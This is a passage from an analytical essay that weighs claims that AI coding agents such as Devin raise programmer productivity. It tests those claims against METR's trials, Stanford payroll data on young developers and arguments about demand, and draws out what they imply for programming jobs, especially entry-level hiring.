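On that podcast, Wang said that Devin's share of commits (saved sets of changes to a program) at Cognition had risen from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March. Yan said that merged pull requests, which are changes added to the main code, had grown sevenfold in "two months, three months, something like that". The number of engineers had grown by about 10%.

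Murray dated the change to December 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could turn a good specification into a finished pull request with little help. Wang thought progress had been more gradual, but Yan said it had sped up in the previous three or four months. Cognition's investor a16z later reported in *Investing in Cognition* that Devin's share of Cognition's production code rose from 13% to more than 90% in a year.

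The podcast's notes describe the sevenfold growth as Devin's, and Devin's pull requests can multiply without the company's total rising nearly as much. So sevenfold growth with 10% more engineers doesn't mean that each engineer was getting more than six times as much done. Suppose Cognition made 100 commits in a week in January, 16 of them by Devin. If Devin's commits then grew sevenfold, to 112, and made up 80% of the total, the total would be 140. That is 1.4 times as many commits as before, or about 1.3 times as many per engineer.

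In this example, commits not made by Devin fall from 84 to 28. Those 84 may not all have been handwritten. Wang had already met people at Cognition who wrote no code themselves, so some of Devin's increase could have come from engineers switching to it from another AI tool.

Even the total number of commits or pull requests doesn't measure useful work, because neither has a fixed size. Devin could fix the shop's returns policy in one pull request, or it could submit three: one to change the policy page, one to repair a test the first broke, and one to restore something the second deleted. The shop would get the same fix, but the count would be three times as high. The count also doesn't include the time people spend writing instructions and checking results. Contrary Research, which is part of a venture capital firm, notes that gains from AI assistants often just move the delay to testing,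 integration and review.

Cognition is also an unusually favourable place to use Devin. Before an agent can test anything, it needs a working copy of a company's software, with passwords and supporting programs. Yan said this had been a problem since Cognition was founded, and Murray said many of his clients lacked a good set-up even for their human programmers.

### METR's trials

A better way to measure the effect is to have the same people do similar work with and without AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to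 add, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor with Anthropic's models.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a problem for Wang's usual kind of evidence, since these developers were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all.

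The slowdown itself is weaker evidence about his forecasts. These programmers knew their projects so well that an assistant could add little to their knowledge, and they mostly worked in an editor rather than handing whole tasks to an agent like Devin. The tools they used are also long out of date.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

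METR thought these estimates were probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. So the trial was likely missing the tasks where AI helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its experiment could no longer measure the speedup well.

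Asynchronous agents made the measurement harder still. A programmer might spend five minutes giving Devin a bug, work on something else for an hour, and then spend ten minutes checking the pull request. The task takes 75 minutes from start to finish but only 15 minutes of the programmer's time, and someone running several agents at once may not know how much time they spent on each.

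## What his argument implies for the number of programming jobs

"Will AI replace programmers?" combines three questions: whether the occupation will survive, how many people it will employ, and whether beginners can enter it. The answers can differ. Farming survived mechanisation with far fewer workers, and a profession can employ about the same number of people for years while hiring hardly any beginners.

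Wang expects the occupation to survive. He argued to Holterhoff that engineering will be the last job, and said that anyone worried about job security should be an AI engineer. He thinks teams can be much smaller, which would reduce the number of jobs, but also that people will want much more software, which would increase it. He doesn't estimate which effect will be larger. He has said little about beginners, though the hiring advice he passes on is bad news for them.

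### Tiny Teams

Wang calls a team "tiny" if its annual recurring revenue, the amount its current subscriptions bring in over a year, is more than $1 million per employee. In Latent Space's *SWE Agents Too Cheap To Meter, The Token Data War* (2025), he credited cheap coding agents with making such teams possible. Two months later he told Holterhoff that what mattered was efficiency, as in "I didn't have to hire an engineer for this".

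In his playbook for Latent Space, Wang summarised the advice of seven teams that together had about 100 people and $200 million in annual recurring revenue, or about $2 million per person. They favoured a crew of fewer than 15 senior generalists, with "much fewer juniors", and paid them more than about 95% of the market. Candidates did paid trial projects of four days to three months. The teams also used AI for customer support, research and marketing, which other companies hire people to do.

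Wang chose these teams as some of the best examples he could find, and he had invested in two of them. The sample leaves out teams that followed the same advice and failed, so it can't show how often the advice works. It also can't show that staying small made these companies successful. Bolt reached $20 million in annual recurring revenue within 60 days with 15 people, and no company could have hired many more in that time. The companies also vary widely around the average. Datalab had seven people and seven-figure revenue, which meets Wang's definition only if the figure was above $7 million.

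Seven companies also can't show what happens to the total number of jobs, which depends on how many such companies people start, how much they grow and how many workers their competitors lose. Every, a media and software start-up in Shawn Wang's sample, has grown to more than 20 employees, according to The Star's *Smaller is better in Silicon Valley’s ‘tiny team’ moment*. Its head, Dan Shipper, said that putting one person with AI tools in charge of each product had let the company hire more people overall. The article also quotes Dashun Wang, a Northwestern University professor, who found in 2019 that small teams tend to introduce new ideas while large ones are good at developing existing ideas. A product that starts with a tiny team may therefore need a bigger one later.

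### One person doing the work of five

Wang also argues that companies want far more software than they have been able to afford, so cheaper code should raise demand. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that total spending or use goes up. In *Programming Deflation*, the programmer Kent Beck contrasts this with the substitution effect, in which machines take over the work and companies need fewer programmers.

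As in O'Reilly's calculation, the number of jobs depends on whether demand grows as fast as each programmer's output. In Wang's example, one person does the work of five, so employment holds steady only if demand grows fivefold. If demand grows threefold, three-fifths of the programmers can do the work, and employment falls by 40%.

The same calculation works with spending. If the price of software falls by 80% and customers buy three times as much, they spend 60% of what they did before, which supports 60% as many programmers at unchanged pay. So employment stays level only if total spending on programmers' work does too. Companies could also keep their prices high and take the savings as profit. There would then be no price cut to increase demand, and four in five of the jobs would disappear.

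Wang doesn't say how much he expects demand to grow. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a 2026 essay, makes a more confident case for growth. It argues that mechanisation destroyed farm jobs because people can eat only so much, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold. Over the same period, the number of American programmers rose from almost none in 1950 to millions. This is good evidence that demand can keep up with rising productivity over decades. To keep up with a fivefold productivity gain within a few years, customers would have to find new uses for software much faster.

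But a fivefold gain may be too high an estimate for most programmers. The essay cites research on 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of releases, or finished versions, by only 30%. Releases grew less, the essay argues, because people still have to decide what to build, check it and answer for the result. If releases are the better measure of output, demand has to grow by 30% to keep everyone employed.

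Wang forecasts software that no human reviews. If he is right, much of that checking would disappear, and each programmer could produce far more than five times as much. Demand would then have to grow just as fast to save the jobs, so this forecast makes his optimism about engineers' job security harder to justify.

### The event software

Wang's idea of replacing his conference company's $200,000-a-year event software with a $2,000 custom build is a good test of the demand argument. At the old cost of programming, writing such a system for one conference business would rarely have made sense. A custom version can also be much smaller than the product it replaces. Wang told Effron that a typical customer doesn't use 90% of Salesforce, the sales software.

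But this new software would create very little work for programmers. Wang would build it himself, and the supplier would lose $200,000 a year, some of which presumably pays its programmers. A hundred customers would each have to spend $2,000 on a custom system to replace that revenue.

The $2,000 probably leaves out most of the upkeep, which could create jobs. Someone has to fix the system when a payment service changes or a sponsor needs a new kind of contract. If Wang's team would also have to finish what he started, the true cost is well above $2,000, and some of the difference would pay people to do that work. The team's resistance to the switch also limits how fast demand can grow, since cheap code doesn't help a company until its staff are willing to rely on it.

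Cheaper code can lead a company to hire programmers, too. Collie (2026), who runs a 50-person consulting firm, wrote that it had hired its first full-stack developer in January and a second in April, and would probably hire a third by year's end. He noted that Meta was cutting 8,000 employees, so many firms like his would have to hire to offset those cuts. There are many such firms, though. According to *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, most software engineers already work outside the software industry.

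### What payroll records show

The best evidence on entry-level jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study first released in August 2025. For the latest version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then measured how employment had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

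Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the most exposed occupations in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

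Software developers are in the group of workers most exposed to AI. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* showed large declines in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers. Collie cites a Stanford figure showing a 20% fall in employment among the youngest developers since late 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had mainly hired fewer young people and had not dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. The change therefore mainly affected young developers looking for a first job.

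The researchers don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Young workers' employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. The difference fell to about 9 points once they accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. The gap was also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

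### Interest rates and over-hiring

The main rival explanation is that technology companies hired too many people when borrowing was cheap and stopped when interest rates rose. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, the number of software engineers grew from 3.2 million in 2010 to 4.7 million in 2022, then fell by 4.3%, or about 200,000, after rates rose. Block, a payments company that blamed AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic. Most of the people interviewed for Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* also blamed interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom more than AI, though they thought AI was affecting some decisions about junior jobs.

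Beginners' trouble finding work also started too early for AI to explain all of it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Advice for Less Experienced Software Engineers in the Current Tech Market* describes a 2022 market in which new graduates already faced hiring freezes and Meta had, for the first time, made no job offers to its graduating interns.

The Stanford researchers replied to the interest-rate argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than other occupations, such as construction. In their August figures, accounting for that sensitivity barely changes the gap for young workers. But their interest-rate data don't distinguish between younger and older workers, so they can't rule out that higher rates hurt beginners most.

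They also conceded that, when they accounted for each firm's overall hiring, the decline among exposed young workers became statistically significant only in 2024, and they attributed at least part of the earlier decline to other causes. Devin didn't appear until March 2024, so coding agents can't have caused the fall in 2023. The 2024 result is also less secure than it looked, because the researchers reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that, after they improved their data, the estimates that account for firms' hiring depended more on their choice of method.

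Interest rates do less to explain why the gap kept widening through June 2026, long after rates peaked. The most likely explanation is that higher rates and earlier over-hiring started the decline in junior developer jobs, and AI has since added to it.

The job figures are better for developers of all ages combined. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* reports a study by Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years at that rate, there would be about 9% fewer jobs than otherwise. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so some of the people no longer counted as employees may have started their own companies. HatchWorks, a software firm, also said that job postings for software engineers were accelerating in early 2026 while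 postings overall stayed flat.

### Yegge and the junior developer

Steve Yegge, a former Amazon and Google engineer, predicted trouble for beginners in a mid-2024 essay, "The Death of the Junior Developer". He summarised it later that year in Sourcegraph's *The death of the stubborn developer*. Software projects have small, self-contained tasks, such as updating a set of tests, which teams often give to juniors, and larger ones that involve planning and fitting the pieces together. Yegge argued that language models could now do most of the small tasks, and that no one would give a junior the planning that was left.

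In the online shop example, correcting the returns period is a small task, while deciding how to keep the assistant up to date whenever a policy changes is a larger one. Programmers usually learn to do the larger tasks by doing many small ones, so Yegge worried that juniors would no longer have a way to become seniors. He compared them to trainee surgeons, who have lost some of their role to surgical robots.

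The routine work Wang described to Holterhoff is much the same as Yegge's small tasks. Wang called it work that "nobody really wants to touch" and didn't discuss its value as training.

Yegge soon changed his mind about who was in danger. By the end of 2024 he thought "junior" was the wrong word, because the people falling behind were those of any age who refused to program by chatting with an AI. A few months later, in *Revenge of the junior developer*, he argued that juniors would do well because they adopted AI faster and cost less. He estimated that a developer running five agents would spend about $100,000 a year on them, and predicted that companies making cuts to pay for this would keep the juniors. He expected "lots of jobs" overall.

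But he also estimated that one busy agent is worth about as much as an extra junior developer and costs $10 to $12 an hour. At that price, a company has little reason to hire a junior for small tasks. The junior has to be worth hiring to supervise agents, and supervising well takes judgement that people used to develop by doing those tasks.

The payroll records fit Yegge's first essay better than his second, since employment has fallen among the youngest developers and grown among older ones. Some people in the industry still side with the second. According to notes from an industry retreat quoted by Willison (2026), juniors are more profitable than ever because AI shortens the period when they cost more than they contribute. Most employers had not acted on that claim by June 2026. The greater concern in the notes is mid-level engineers who joined during the hiring boom and may lack the fundamentals.

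Yegge worked for Sourcegraph, which sold an AI coding assistant, so he had an interest in telling programmers they would fall behind without one. Willison pointed this out in *The Death of the Junior Developer* in 2024, but said that Yegge's anecdotes matched his own experience.

Wang hasn't made a comparable argument about juniors. In the Holterhoff interview, the closest he came was saying that newcomers can become experts in language models more easily than in Java, which has 30 years of history to learn. In April 2026, he told Effron that people who start a company and fail can treat the attempt as a job interview with an AI lab. Both routes are encouraging for people who can afford to train themselves, but neither creates junior jobs.

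He has said even less about layoffs. In the Tiny Teams playbook, he titled the entry on Datalab "Layoffs = Good", but the text below it is about hiring senior generalists carefully.

The playbook also leaves open where those senior generalists will come from. A tiny team can do without juniors because other employers have already trained the people it hires. If most employers followed this advice, experienced engineers would become scarce as the current ones retired, unless beginners found another way to learn or agents took over senior work too.
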